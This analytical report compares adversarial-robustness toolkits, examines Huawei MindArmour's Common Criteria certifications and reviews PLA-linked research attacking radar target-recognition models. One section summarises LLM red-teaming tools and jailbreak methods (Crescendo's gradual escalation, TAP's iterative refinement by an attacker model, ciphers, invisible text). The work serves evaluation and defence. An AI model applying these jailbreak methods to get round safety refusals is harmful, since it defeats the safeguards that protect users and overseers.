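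Mao and colleagues compare ten tools on five features: benchmarks and training methods for adversarial images, the same two for other unusual images, and tools for analyzing models. Only EasyRobust has all five. The comparison understates what ART covers. ART's documentation includes object detection, speech recognition and tabular data, but the comparison has no columns for these, and Mao and colleagues place ART among early tools that deal only with attacks and defenses for image classifiers.

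The Chinese toolkits led in a few areas. By 2019 Baidu's researchers had attacked commercial image services and shown a T-shirt that hid its wearer from a detector, while the Western libraries mostly altered image files to attack models the tester already had. ART has since caught up. It can attack any service that returns predictions, and its tools for physical patterns are more general than AdvBox's single demonstration.

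From about 2020, MindArmour included a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage, and ART's documentation lists nothing similar. This lead is of limited use, given the evidence that neuron coverage is a poor guide to faults.

### What users of MindSpore and PaddlePaddle can do

Neither ART nor Foolbox supports MindSpore or PaddlePaddle directly. A team with a MindSpore model can still use either library in one of four ways, with some drawbacks.

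The simplest way to connect a model to ART is to give ART a function that takes images and returns the model's predictions. This works for any framework but allows only black-box attacks. These include Square Attack, which MindArmour lacks and which is the part of AutoAttack that needs no gradients.

The team could also have Foolbox estimate the gradients by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes. Checking every value of a 224 × 224 color image separately takes at least 150,528 queries per attack step. Foolbox also has a method that samples random changes, which needs fewer queries but gives less accurate estimates.

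A third way is to write an adapter that passes MindSpore's gradients to ART. The team then gets most of ART's white-box attacks, but has to make sure the gradients are correct.

The last option is to convert the model to PyTorch and attack the copy. The team should confirm that both versions give nearly the same class scores on a large set of images. Even then, tiny numerical differences can change how an adversarial example is classified, since these examples often lie just across a class boundary. The team should run each one on the original model and count only those that fool it.

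For a team with little time, MindArmour is the easy choice for MindSpore, and AdvBox or its successor PaddleSleeve is the easy choice for PaddlePaddle.

Western libraries can drop frameworks too. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* records the end of support for MXNet and TensorFlow 1, although ART's documentation still lists both. Foolbox 2 worked with seven frameworks, while Foolbox 3 runs natively in three.

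### AI-Infra-Guard and its Western counterparts

AI-Infra-Guard has different competitors. The closest are garak, a language model scanner that appeared in 2023 and is now maintained by Nvidia, and PyRIT, which Microsoft released in 2024. Garak sends a model large sets of prepared prompts and uses automatic detectors to flag failures in the replies. PyRIT gives testers components for building their own attacks, including ones in which a second model converses with the target and a third scores the replies.

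Tencent's team built AI-Infra-Guard's jailbreak module, which does similar work, on another Western framework, DeepTeam. Many of its newer attacks come from published research. NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.4* (2026) lists two new strategies for testing tool servers, Crescendo and TAP. Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers devised, starts with harmless questions and moves toward a forbidden one in small steps. In TAP, an attacking model writes several versions of a request, discards the weak ones and develops the rest. The next month, NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.9* (2026) listed more than 20 single-message methods, such as ciphers and invisible text, and six multi-message methods.

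Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard differs from garak and PyRIT mainly in that, besides running jailbreak tests, it scans servers for known flaws and audits the tools that agents call. The other two concentrate on the model's replies. NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.6.0* (2026) extends this to the services through which companies buy access to a model, with a security check and a test for tampered replies. Any of the three could measure how well a model refuses harmful requests, but an organization that wants to check a whole installation would get more from AI-Infra-Guard.

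### The same attack in different libraries

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the project that ranked 102 attacks (see the first section), explains how it compared versions of the same attack and why the results differed.

An attack's optimality score measures how close it came to the smallest change that any of the attacks found for each image. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the smallest changes that fool it are 2, 4, 6 and 8 pixel levels, an average of 5. A weaker attack needs 3, 6, 9 and 12. The calculation caps changes at 8, the smallest limit at which the best results fool the model on every image, so the weaker attack's numbers become 3, 6, 8 and 8, an average of 6.25. Its score is (8 − 6.25)/(8 − 5), or 58%. An attack that matched the best result on every image would score 100%, and one that found nothing within the limit would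 score 0%.

Cinà and colleagues ran nearly all the attacks with their default settings and allowed each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. The table shows scores for different versions of Auto-PGD.

| Test | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | Inventors' code | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | ART | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l1 | Inventors' code | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, l1 | ART | 25.6% |
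| ImageNet, l∞ | AdvLib | 97.0% |
| ImageNet, l∞ | Inventors' code | 39.1% |

The l1 measure adds up the changes to all the pixel values. ART scores low on it largely because it starts the attack from five random points by default, while the inventors' code starts from one. ART's version therefore uses up its passes before trying the smaller budgets. The gap might shrink with more computing time. On ImageNet, the inventors' code did worse than AdvLib's version, which uses the DLR loss by default instead of cross-entropy.

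Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. Testers notice a crash, but a poor default produces a normal-looking report in which the model seems robust.

The tests covered six libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, AdvLib, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust. None came from a Chinese company, so the scores of AdvBox, MindArmour and EasyRobust are unknown. What can be inferred differs for each:

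- AdvBox can't claim Foolbox's good results. Those belong to the rewritten version 3, and AdvBox descends from the first.
- EasyRobust uses the inventors' code, which did poorly on ImageNet with cross-entropy. The weakness matters less here because AutoAttack also runs Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and keeps the worst result for each image.
- MindArmour would probably score badly with its default settings. Its PGD takes five steps of a fixed size, and none of the top-ranked attacks in AttackBench used a fixed step. A skilled tester could raise the number of steps and shrink them.

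A laboratory could check MindArmour by loading the same model into MindSpore and PyTorch and running each attack in both. FGSM without a random start is the best attack to begin with. It has no random element, so two correct versions with the same budget should produce the same image apart from rounding. A visible difference would point to an error in the code, the image preparation or the converted model. PGD should come next, with the same starting point and step size in both. For attacks that involve random choices, the laboratory would need to run each version several times on a few hundred images and compare the smallest change each finds per image.

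## What outside evaluators found when they tested MindArmour

SGS Brightsight, a commercial security laboratory in Delft, has evaluated MindArmour twice under the Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for checking the security claims of IT products. Both evaluations led to a certificate. The laboratory repeated Huawei's tests and got the expected results, so MindArmour's main attacks and defenses work roughly as Huawei documented them. The certificates provide much less evidence of how strong those attacks are, and they don't cover models that users test or harden with the tool.

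### Two certificates and their levels

Huawei sponsored both evaluations and wrote the Security Target for each, the document that states what the laboratory has to check. A separate certification body then reviewed the laboratory's work and issued the certificate under the Dutch national scheme.

| | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Product | MindSpore 1.2 with MindArmour 1.2.1 | MindSpore 1.9 with MindArmour 1.9.1 |
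| Certificate issued | April 4, 2022 | April 15, 2024 |
| Certificate expires | April 4, 2027 | April 15, 2029 |
| Level | EAL2+ | EAL4+ |
| Certification body | TÜV Rheinland Nederland | TrustCB |
| Test effort | Six weeks | Six weeks |

Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7. Each higher level requires more detailed documentation and more rigorous testing, according to Huawei's (2025) announcement about a storage product that also reached EAL4+. At EAL4, the laboratory also sees source code and a more detailed design, and it assumes a somewhat more capable attacker than at EAL2. The plus sign here means that Huawei also has procedures for handling reported flaws. Huawei (2023) announced a higher level, EAL6+, for the kernel of its HongMeng operating system after an evaluation by the same laboratory.

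The level describes how thoroughly the laboratory checked the developer's claims, not how demanding those claims are. A developer could have a claim of 35% accuracy under attack checked at EAL4, and the model would still fail on about two in three attacked images.

### What the evaluations covered

Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) includes only two functions in the evaluation's scope, both for image classifiers. One generates adversarial examples against an unprotected model, and the other retrains a model on such examples so that it resists them. *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022) lists the same two functions. Huawei's product description also mentions MindArmour's fuzzer and privacy tools, but no requirement covers them, so the laboratory had no criteria to test them against.

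The six input detectors are also missing from the requirements. Huawei attributes its defenses to a "detection module" but then describes training a network on altered images.

Huawei notes that developers can use the software to extract robustness and privacy metrics for judging third-party models, but lists this function as outside the evaluation. The exclusion matters a great deal for qualification because a body deciding whether a supplier's model may enter service would want that function. Huawei also notes that the evaluation concerns attacking and hardening models in general, "not the individual models themselves".

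The Security Target also assumes that the computers are secure, the training data is trustworthy, the developer uses MindArmour properly, and the application checks the format of its inputs. The evaluation therefore doesn't cover attackers who corrupt the training data.

### The "Artificial Intelligence" class

The Common Criteria's catalogue of standard security requirements covers subjects such as access control and encryption, but not adversarial examples. Huawei therefore used the option to add its own requirements and wrote a new class called "Artificial Intelligence" (FAI), with one family of requirements for attacks (FAI_DLA) and one for defenses (FAI_DLD).

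Each requirement is a template with blanks. The attack template asks the developer to fill in four things:

- the attack
- the kinds of network it works on
- what the attacker must know
- how far accuracy must fall

For FGSM, Huawei specified an attacker who knows the trained parameters and approximately knows the loss function. It tested LeNet5, a small network, on MNIST and the much larger ResNet50 on CIFAR-10.

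Huawei says an attacker might target a model's accuracy, the privacy of its training data or the secrecy of the model itself, but it wrote requirements only for accuracy.

An institution outside Huawei that wanted an acceptance requirement for its own models could fill in the defense template with its own networks and budget and set a minimum accuracy. It would have to choose that minimum itself, because the class provides the form of a requirement but no numbers.

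For many kinds of product, buyers and vendors have agreed on a Protection Profile, a common set of requirements that makes certificates comparable. Huawei does not claim conformance to any. According to MindSpore, Huawei's developers set the security objectives together with SGS Brightsight, so the laboratory helped define the objectives it then tested. Some cooperation was hard to avoid because, according to MindSpore, this was the first Common Criteria certification of an AI framework. Zhang Kaifan, an SGS Brightsight executive, said the project had proved that certifying AI frameworks is possible.

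### The pass rule for attacks

The 2022 Security Target covers five white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA) and all six black-box attacks listed in MindArmour's current documentation. Ten of the 15 white-box attacks in that documentation, including the momentum and diverse input methods, have no certified requirement.

Huawei ran each attack on a trained network and recorded the remaining accuracy, x. When the laboratory repeats the test under the same conditions, the attack counts as effective if accuracy falls below a threshold:

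T = x + 0.2 · (1 − x)

FGSM at ε = 8/255 reduced the accuracy of a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 from 0.9493 to 0.1598. The threshold is therefore 0.1598 + 0.8402 × 0.2 = 0.3278, and a repeat passes if it leaves the network with accuracy below that.

Rearranging the formula gives 1 − T = 0.8 · (1 − x), so a repeat's error rate must be more than 80% of the rate Huawei recorded. Huawei's FGSM test produced errors on 84.02% of the images, so a repeat must produce errors on more than 67.22%.

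This rule is a sensible way to check that a result is repeatable, since attacks and training can vary a little between runs. But the reference value is MindArmour's own earlier result, so the rule doesn't check whether either result is accurate.

The accuracy under attack, x, is therefore always below the threshold, T, unless the network classifies every image correctly and x is exactly 1. None of Huawei's attacks is completely ineffective, but an attack that did nothing and left accuracy at 0.9493 would still pass, because the threshold would be 0.9493 + 0.0507 × 0.2 = 0.9594.

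The results for ResNet50 show how much the recorded strength varies.

| Attack | Stated budget | Accuracy after attack | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 5 steps | 8/255 | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Pointwise | None | 8.1% | 26.5% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | None | 9.6% | 27.7% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 16.0% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | None | 20.5% | 36.4% |
| Particle swarm | None | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | None | 64.4% | 71.5% |

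The Carlini–Wagner result is the most suspicious. The attack has no fixed perturbation budget, so with suitable settings it should fool an undefended network on nearly every image. In Huawei's test, the network still classified 64.4% of images correctly under this attack, but none under PGD at 8/255. The same attack succeeded every time against LeNet5. Huawei lists only one setting for the attack, a learning rate of 0.005, so the cause isn't clear from the Security Target. A tester who relied on this attack with these settings would overestimate a model's robustness, yet the attack still qualifies as "effective" under Huawei's rule.

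The rule also leaves out the size of the change, because accuracy alone decides whether an attack passes. Huawei defines an adversarial example as an altered input that a person can still judge correctly, but for NES, a black-box attack, it allows a change of 0.5 to MNIST digits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn black and white into the same gray and erase the digit. Failing on such an image doesn't necessarily show a weakness in the network.

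All these tests use unprotected networks, against which even a poor attack does well. The quality of an attack's implementation matters most on hardened models. A PGD implementation that left an undefended ResNet50 with 19% accuracy would pass, although a correct one at this budget should reduce accuracy to almost zero. The certificate therefore doesn't show how close MindArmour's attacks come to the best available ones, which Cinà and colleagues' comparison also left open.

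### The pass rule for hardened models

Under Huawei's rule for defenses, accuracy in a repeat test must exceed 80% of the value Huawei recorded, both on the original images and on attacked images. The table gives the minimum in brackets after each result. NAD is MindArmour's adversarial training with FGSM, and the other method trains on PGD examples.

| Network and data | Training | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under attack, before training | Accuracy under attack, after training |
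|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, MNIST | NAD | 98.4% (78.7%) | 37.7% | 93.5% (74.8%) |
| LeNet5, MNIST | PGD | 97.9% (78.3%) | 11.5% | 93.9% (75.1%) |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | NAD | 85.6% (68.5%) | 16.0% | 60.4% (48.3%) |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 83.5% (66.8%) | 0.0% | 43.6% (34.8%) |

The last row is the most informative because it combines the harder dataset with the stronger attack. PGD training raised the network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 43.55% but lowered its accuracy on original images from 94.93% to 83.49%. The hardened network still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images. A later version of MindArmour would also pass if its training left the network with 67% accuracy on original images and 35% under attack.

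These figures are somewhat worse than published ones. Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 87.3% accuracy on original images and 50.0% under seven steps of PGD at the same perturbation budget. The gap isn't evidence of an error in MindArmour, because Mądry's team used a different network and Huawei trained for only five passes over the data. A short run was enough for Huawei's purpose, which was to show that the function works.

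The network's real robustness is probably lower than 43.6%. Huawei's PGD takes five steps of 4/255 within a budget of 8/255. Like MindArmour's default settings, it skips most of the values that the budget allows unless it starts from a random point. More and smaller steps would probably find more adversarial examples. Neither Security Target includes AutoAttack, which appeared two years before the first certificate.

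Huawei also tested each hardened network only with the type of attack used in its training. The two ResNet50 rows therefore don't show which defense is better, because NAD's 60.4% is accuracy under FGSM and the other network's 43.6% is accuracy under PGD. FGSM training may give no resistance to PGD, so the ranking might well reverse if both networks faced the same attack. Testing the NAD network with PGD would have settled this, but the Security Target gives no such result.

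### The laboratory's own tests

SGS Brightsight first repeated all of Huawei's tests, using scripts that Huawei supplied. The evaluators then also checked the software's version and tested whether adversarial examples from MindArmour fool other AI models. Testing on other models is useful because an attack that works only on networks the developer chose would be a poor test tool.

In penetration testing, the evaluators tried to defeat MindArmour by attacking models it had hardened, using adversarial examples they made with other AI frameworks. Brown and colleagues put the total test effort at six weeks, all of it on "logical" tests, which target the software and involve no physical attack on hardware. The evaluators found no exploitable vulnerabilities.

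The attacks from other frameworks are the most independent part of the evaluation, since they didn't come from Huawei's code. They are also the hardest part to interpret, because Brown and colleagues name none of the frameworks, attacks or budgets and give no accuracy figures. The strength of the test depends heavily on whether the evaluators had the hardened models' gradients. Other frameworks can't read gradients directly from a MindSpore model, so the evaluators may have computed the adversarial examples on a different model and transferred them, which is a weaker test, as Mądry and colleagues' results showed.

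The laboratory found no exploitable vulnerabilities even though a hardened network fails on 56% of attacked images. This is because the laboratory judges a product against its Security Target, and under Huawei's, an accuracy of 34.8% is acceptable for this network. A military evaluator would be wrong to take the finding to mean that the product resists attack.

The details are in the laboratory's evaluation technical report, which contains proprietary information and isn't public. A buyer with enough influence could ask Huawei for it. That would be worth doing before relying on the certificate, since the report should show which attacks the evaluators tried.

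### What changed in the second evaluation

The robustness tests did not get harder in the move from EAL2+ to EAL4+, as far as the public documents show. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) uses the same requirement class, two networks, eleven attacks and pass rules as in 2022. The white-box and defense results are identical to four decimal places, and only three black-box results differ.

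| Attack | Network | Accuracy after attack, 2022 | Accuracy after attack, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | LeNet5 | 8.95% | 7.86% |
| Particle swarm | ResNet50 | 23.75% | 23.60% |
| HopSkipJump | LeNet5 | 12.13% | 11.25% |

Hardening a network involves random choices, so a new training run rarely gives the same accuracy to four decimal places. Huawei probably copied the older figures and updated only a few. The change history supports this, since it records an update to the black-box results in November 2023 and none to the others. Copying them wouldn't invalidate the certificate, because the laboratory reran Huawei's tests on the new version and used the old figures as reference values.

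*Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024) reports the same six weeks of effort and describes the penetration tests in the same words. The technical report might show differences that the summary leaves out. The only new element in the public account is the reuse of three audit reports on the sites where Huawei develops and produces the software. The higher level thus adds evidence about Huawei's design documents, code and development process. This evidence is valuable to a buyer worried that someone might tamper with the tool, but it adds nothing new about how well MindArmour's attacks find weaknesses in a model.

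The second certificate was also already out of date when it was issued. MindArmour 2.0.0 came out in late 2022 or early 2023, more than a year before SGS Brightsight finished evaluating version 1.9.1. Brown notes that the results apply only to the version evaluated. A maintenance update can extend a certificate to a changed version, but sec-certs' *Huawei MindSpore 1.9*, an entry in a database of security certificates, lists none. A team that installs the current MindArmour is therefore using an uncertified version.

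### Where the certificates count

Countries accept each other's Common Criteria certificates under two agreements. Since 2014, the worldwide one, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, has covered evaluations up to EAL2 plus flaw handling. It covers higher levels only for products that follow a Protection Profile agreed between the members, and MindSpore follows none. The arrangement fully covers the 2022 certificate. For the 2024 certificate, members outside Europe have to recognize only the EAL2 parts of the evaluation, not the additional work for EAL4, which includes the source code review.

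Signatories to the European agreement, SOG-IS, recognize certificates for all kinds of products up to EAL4. They include Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, so those countries recognize the second certificate in full. China belongs to neither agreement, so a Chinese ministry or arms company does not have to accept a Dutch certificate, but it can treat one as useful information.

The certificate from TÜV Rheinland (2022) states that it isn't an endorsement of the product and carries no warranty. Both certification reports advise customers to decide for themselves when they need a new assessment, because attack methods develop. This advice is important for adversarial attacks because a certificate lasts five years, and the attacks in the Security Target were already several years old when the laboratory tested them.

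### Huawei's text-recognition service and the German criteria

Huawei Cloud sells an optical character recognition (OCR) service, which reads the text in images. According to MindSpore (2022), the service passed an independent audit in December 2021 against the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4). Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published the catalogue in February 2021 as an extension of its general criteria for cloud services. AIC4 (BSI, 2021) sets a baseline level of security for AI services, which independent auditors can assess. MindSpore also reports that Huawei had advised BSI on the catalogue, drawing on a pilot project.

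Before the audit, Huawei's own technical team tested the OCR models with MindArmour. The team reported that a model for locating text in images was less than 66% accurate under attack. The English version of the announcement gives "just 66%" and attributes the result to "noise check, PGD, and PSO" (particle swarm). "Noise check" is probably a mistranslation of "salt-and-pepper noise", since the Chinese words for "check" and "salt-and-pepper" sound nearly the same and MindArmour includes a salt-and-pepper noise attack.

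Huawei's team then added adversarial example detection and trained the models on more varied data. It reported over 95% accuracy in identifying adversarial examples.

In the English wording, the 66% is the share of text boxes that the model handles correctly under attack, and the 95% is the share of adversarial examples that a detector recognizes as such, so the two figures aren't a before-and-after comparison. The Chinese wording is ambiguous and could also mean that the improved models read over 95% of malicious images correctly, which would be a far stronger result. Neither version gives the perturbation budget, the number of images, the accuracy without an attack or the rate of false alarms. The 66% may not describe Huawei's service, because the Chinese text presents it as an example of a weakness in most OCR services.

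An outside auditor passed the service, but the published robustness figures are Huawei's own. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* describes the audit as input to a cloud customer's own risk analysis, so passing doesn't show that the service is robust enough for a particular use.

Even so, this is better evidence of practical use than either certificate. Staff assigned to assess a real service ran MindArmour on it, found weaknesses and changed the models, which is laboratory testing as defined in the first section. But the testers worked for Huawei, which makes both the tool and the service, and the customers were ordinary cloud users. The case shows that MindArmour can support such a process, but not whether anyone outside Huawei has used it that way.

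In June 2023, a year and a half after Huawei's audit, BSI (2023) said in slides at a conference of the EU's cybersecurity agency that the methods and tools for auditing AI systems were either missing or not yet practical enough to use. BSI has since drafted a broader audit framework called A5. According to the German security consultancy usd, A5's first criteria form a baseline that doesn't depend on the technology or the application. An auditor of an image classifier would still have to choose the attacks, the budget and the minimum accuracy.

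## Which toolkits defense-linked researchers name in their papers

Chinese defense-linked researchers publish openly on adversarial attacks, but a small set of searches found no paper in which they ran any of the four corporate toolkits. The closest case is a 2022 review from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) that describes AdvBox and nine other toolkits. This is citation, the weakest of the four levels of use.

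The searches paired AdvBox with the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the Army Engineering University, and MindArmour and Foolbox with NUDT. They didn't cover EasyRobust, AI-Infra-Guard, CleverHans, ART or torchattacks (a PyTorch attack library), or any theses, patents or state arms companies. A master's thesis that uses MindArmour could easily exist. Classified work wouldn't appear even in a complete search.

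### NUDT's comparison of ten toolkits

*A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports no experiments of its own and describes no military model. Three of its four authors list test and evaluation among their research interests, and one of them, Yang Kewei, also lists defense acquisition, so their field is close to qualification.

Four of the ten toolkits come from China. The table shows what Li and colleagues found in each as of March 2022.

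| Toolkit | Developer | Attacks | Defenses | PGD listed | AutoAttack listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEEPSEC | Zhejiang University | 16 | 13 | Yes | No |
| Ares | Tsinghua University | 19 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| AdvBox | Baidu | 10 | 6 | No | No |
| AISafety | Beihang University | 20 | 5 | Yes | No |

AdvBox has the fewest attacks of the four toolkits. Li and colleagues list the same attacks for it as Baidu's code documentation, which leaves out PGD. A reader choosing a Chinese toolkit from this table would have little reason to pick AdvBox unless their model ran on PaddlePaddle.

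MindArmour isn't among the ten, although Huawei had released it about two years earlier. EasyRobust had come out only a month before. MindArmour's absence is weak evidence that it was not well known among NUDT's evaluation researchers.

Li and colleagues name Foolbox, CleverHans and ART as the most used toolkits. They ranked the toolkits by counting Google Scholar citations of each toolkit's paper and treating each citation as a use. But a paper can cite a toolkit without running it, as their own review does with all ten. The count also favors older toolkits, which have had more time to collect citations.

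### What the NUDT authors ask of a test

Li and colleagues set out three rules for evaluating robustness. Testers should try many combinations of attack settings, not only the defaults. They should report accuracy on unaltered images, because a model that resists attacks but fails on ordinary inputs is useless. They should also decide whether the application calls for the worst result or the average, and report the variance if they use the average.

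The rule about settings would exclude a MindArmour test run with default values. The accuracy rule causes more difficulty, because Li and colleagues consider it unacceptable to gain robustness by losing accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training nearly always does this, so a strict evaluator would reject most hardened models. Separate minimums for accuracy on unaltered and attacked images would be easier to apply.

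They also depart from common usage by defining "adversarial accuracy" as the share of attacked images the model gets wrong, and they call the share it gets right "adversarial classification accuracy". A contract that required an adversarial accuracy of at least 70% would therefore mean opposite things to readers using different definitions, unless it included the formula.

The review rates 35 metrics by how closely they reflect adversarial robustness. It gives the lowest rating to all three neuron coverage measures, which MindArmour also offers. Li and colleagues still think high coverage makes a test result more credible, but experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues give reason to doubt this.

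They recommend future work on black-box attacks that combine adversarial changes with natural noise, because an attacker in the field rarely knows the whole model. This describes the threat sensibly but doesn't justify skipping white-box tests. Among the Chinese toolkits, MindArmour's fuzzer comes closest to combining adversarial changes with natural noise.

Li and colleagues also conclude that the field had no fair, uniform metric or method for evaluating adversarial robustness. Because they specialize in test and evaluation, their conclusion suggests that the PLA had no public standard for such tests in 2022, though it could have had an internal one.

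### Radar experiments without a named toolkit

NUDT's radar researchers have run attacks themselves. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models* (2021), Sun, Chen and colleagues studied models that recognize targets in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which satellites and aircraft can take at night and through cloud. Four of the five researchers work at an NUDT laboratory for electromagnetic effects, and the fifth is at the Beijing Institute of Remote Sensing Information. They write that satellites and drones now collect more images than analysts can read in time, and they expect recognition models to run on board.

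Their main test used 420 ship images from FUSAR-Ship, a dataset from China's Gaofen-3 satellite. They trained ResNet101, a larger relative of ResNet50, to tell container ships, cargo ships, fishing boats and tankers apart, and kept a fifth of the images for testing. FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255. The other attacks looked for the smallest change that would fool the model.

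| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Share of pixels changed | Average largest change, in pixel levels | Similarity to the original (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62.8% | 97% | 16.0 | 0.08 |
| PGD | 29.1% | 93% | 16.0 | 0.23 |
| DeepFool | 29.1% | 39% | 9.4 | 0.90 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 40.7% | 24% | 8.8 | 0.96 |
| HopSkipJump | 62.8% | 74% | 7.8 | 0.68 |
| Single pixel | 79.8% | 0.002% | 255 | 0.90 |

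A perturbation budget designed for photographs may not suit radar. A ship image is mostly dark sea, so changing nearly every pixel by 16 levels leaves little of the original structure, and FGSM's images have a similarity score of only 0.08. An evaluator of radar models would have to set a new budget, perhaps by asking image analysts which changes they notice.

The accuracy figures probably overstate the network's robustness. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner left accuracies of 29% and 41%, even though neither attack has a fixed budget and Sun and colleagues don't mention any hardening. This suggests the attacks were weak, as Carlini–Wagner was in Huawei's certification tests. The test set was also tiny. Most of the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 86 images, so one image changes the accuracy by 1.2 points and the standard error is about five points. The table omits accuracy on unaltered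 images, which Li and colleagues' rules would require.

Sun and colleagues name no toolkit. Neither MindArmour nor AdvBox could have supplied all six attacks in their results, because MindArmour has no single-pixel attack and neither of AdvBox's lists includes HopSkipJump. ART has all six, and older versions of Foolbox may have included them too. The group could also have combined several libraries or written its own code.

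Sun and colleagues report an average confidence of adversarial class (ACAC) of 7.52 for PGD and infinity for the single-pixel attack. MindArmour's version of ACAC averages probabilities and can't exceed 1, so these figures didn't come directly from its documented function. The group may have divided the model's confidence in the wrong class by its confidence in the correct one, which would give an infinite value when the correct class has zero confidence. They could still have used MindArmour for some of the attacks.

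The same researchers trained the image classifier VGG-16 and tested it on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles. They used PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner to make it mistake a BTR-70 armored personnel carrier for a ZIL-131 truck. Under PGD, the network's internal responses to the altered image resembled its responses to a truck from the second layer onward. Under the other two attacks, the resemblance appeared only in the last convolutional layer, the thirteenth. A detector that monitors only one layer might therefore catch one kind of attack and miss another.

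Their PGD budget of 0.3 matches MindArmour's default, but this is weak evidence that they used MindArmour, because Mądry and colleagues had already used 0.3 for handwritten digits and many researchers copied it.

### Attacks that no toolkit supplied

Sun and colleagues also attacked two sensors at once. They trained one ResNet18 on optical images and another on radar images of the same places, with five classes: residential areas, industrial areas, forest, sand and water. They then modified the single-pixel attack to change the same pixel position in both images, by a different amount in each. The search started with 100 random candidates and ran for 100 rounds, keeping the most effective ones.

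The attack lowered the optical model's accuracy from 92.4% to 31.0% and the radar model's from 81.2% to 42.1%. One attack could therefore defeat both checks in a military system that compares optical and radar images for safety. However, the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so each pixel covered a far larger share of the scene than in a full-size image.

None of the four corporate toolkits lists an attack on two sensors at once, so the group had to write at least part of this code. A common reason researchers bypass toolkits is that they need a new attack to get a paper published, and toolkits contain attacks that others have already published.

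Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks*, give another example. They worked at the PLA Strategic Support Force's Information Engineering University and attacked automatic target recognition in radar images. They started from the momentum iterative method, which both AdvBox and MindArmour include, and made three changes:

- They add random speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar images, so that the attack relies less on the noise pattern that one model has learned.
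- They use a different optimizer to find a good direction faster.
- They use another form of momentum to keep the search from getting stuck.

The researchers' transfer attack had a success rate 3 to 55 points higher than earlier attacks on MSTAR and 6 to 57.5 points higher on FUSAR-Ship, depending heavily on which earlier attack it was compared with. Their attack starts from the momentum method, which a toolkit contains, but this doesn't show that they used the toolkit, because the method adds only a few lines to FGSM.

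*A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2024), from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, describes a defense that detects adversarial examples among radar images. The first step checks each image's frequencies, its patterns of fine and coarse detail, for signs of tampering. The second step passes the remaining images to two models, only one of which has had adversarial training, to find adversarial examples the first step missed. The researchers report catching at least 95.73% of adversarial examples.

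Wan's and Wang's teams both ran experiments, the second of the four levels of use, but neither team is known to have used a corporate toolkit in them.

NUDT's work on ships is closer to how a test laboratory would operate. In *The Research for the Robustness of SAR Ship Identification CNN*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2020) attacked several networks with methods based on gradients, decision boundaries and black-box access, then designed defenses for the weaknesses they found. The group continued this work in a conference paper, *Adversarial Robustness Evaluation of Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based SAR ATR Algorithm* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021). The group tested models it had trained on public images, so the work is still research and not a decision about a system proposed for service.

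### Beihang's own platform

Beihang University is one of seven universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry, often called the Seven Sons of National Defence. Its AISafety library covers attacks, noise, evaluation and hardening. According to Li and colleagues, the library works with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, comes with four ready-made test models, and lets users add their own. It computes 29 of the 37 metrics in their appendix, compared with six for ART.

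AISafety's list of attacks suggests that its developers at Beihang took their design from DEEPSEC, Zhejiang University's platform. AISafety includes 15 of DEEPSEC's 16 attacks, and several carry the same unusual abbreviations, such as BLB for a version of L-BFGS. The other five are four black-box methods (the boundary attack, NES, SPSA and ZOO) and a set of natural corruptions.

The link to corporate code is much weaker. AISafety shares eight of AdvBox's ten documented attacks, but nearly all of these are standard methods that most libraries include. It lacks the two more unusual ones, the single-pixel and local search attacks. It also lacks four of MindArmour's six black-box attacks: HopSkipJump, the genetic attack, particle swarm and pointwise. Beihang's team therefore appears to have built on academic work, though only comparing the source files could rule out copied code.

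Researchers at NUDT have also drawn on Beihang's work. Sun and colleagues' table of metrics includes the distance from an input to the nearest boundary with each of the other classes, a measure that Li and colleagues credit to the paper behind AISafety. Sun's team adopted at least the definitions and may have used the software. A defense-linked laboratory can therefore get a Chinese toolkit from a university with defense ties, without relying on Huawei or Baidu.

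### MindSpore grants and ports

Huawei and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI) fund academic work through the CAAI-Huawei MindSpore Open Fund. One search for papers on adversarial robustness that acknowledge the fund found none. An acknowledgment of the fund in a defense-linked group's paper would show only that Huawei's program had supported the research. A paper with MindSpore code would show that the researchers used Huawei's framework, but not that they used MindArmour.

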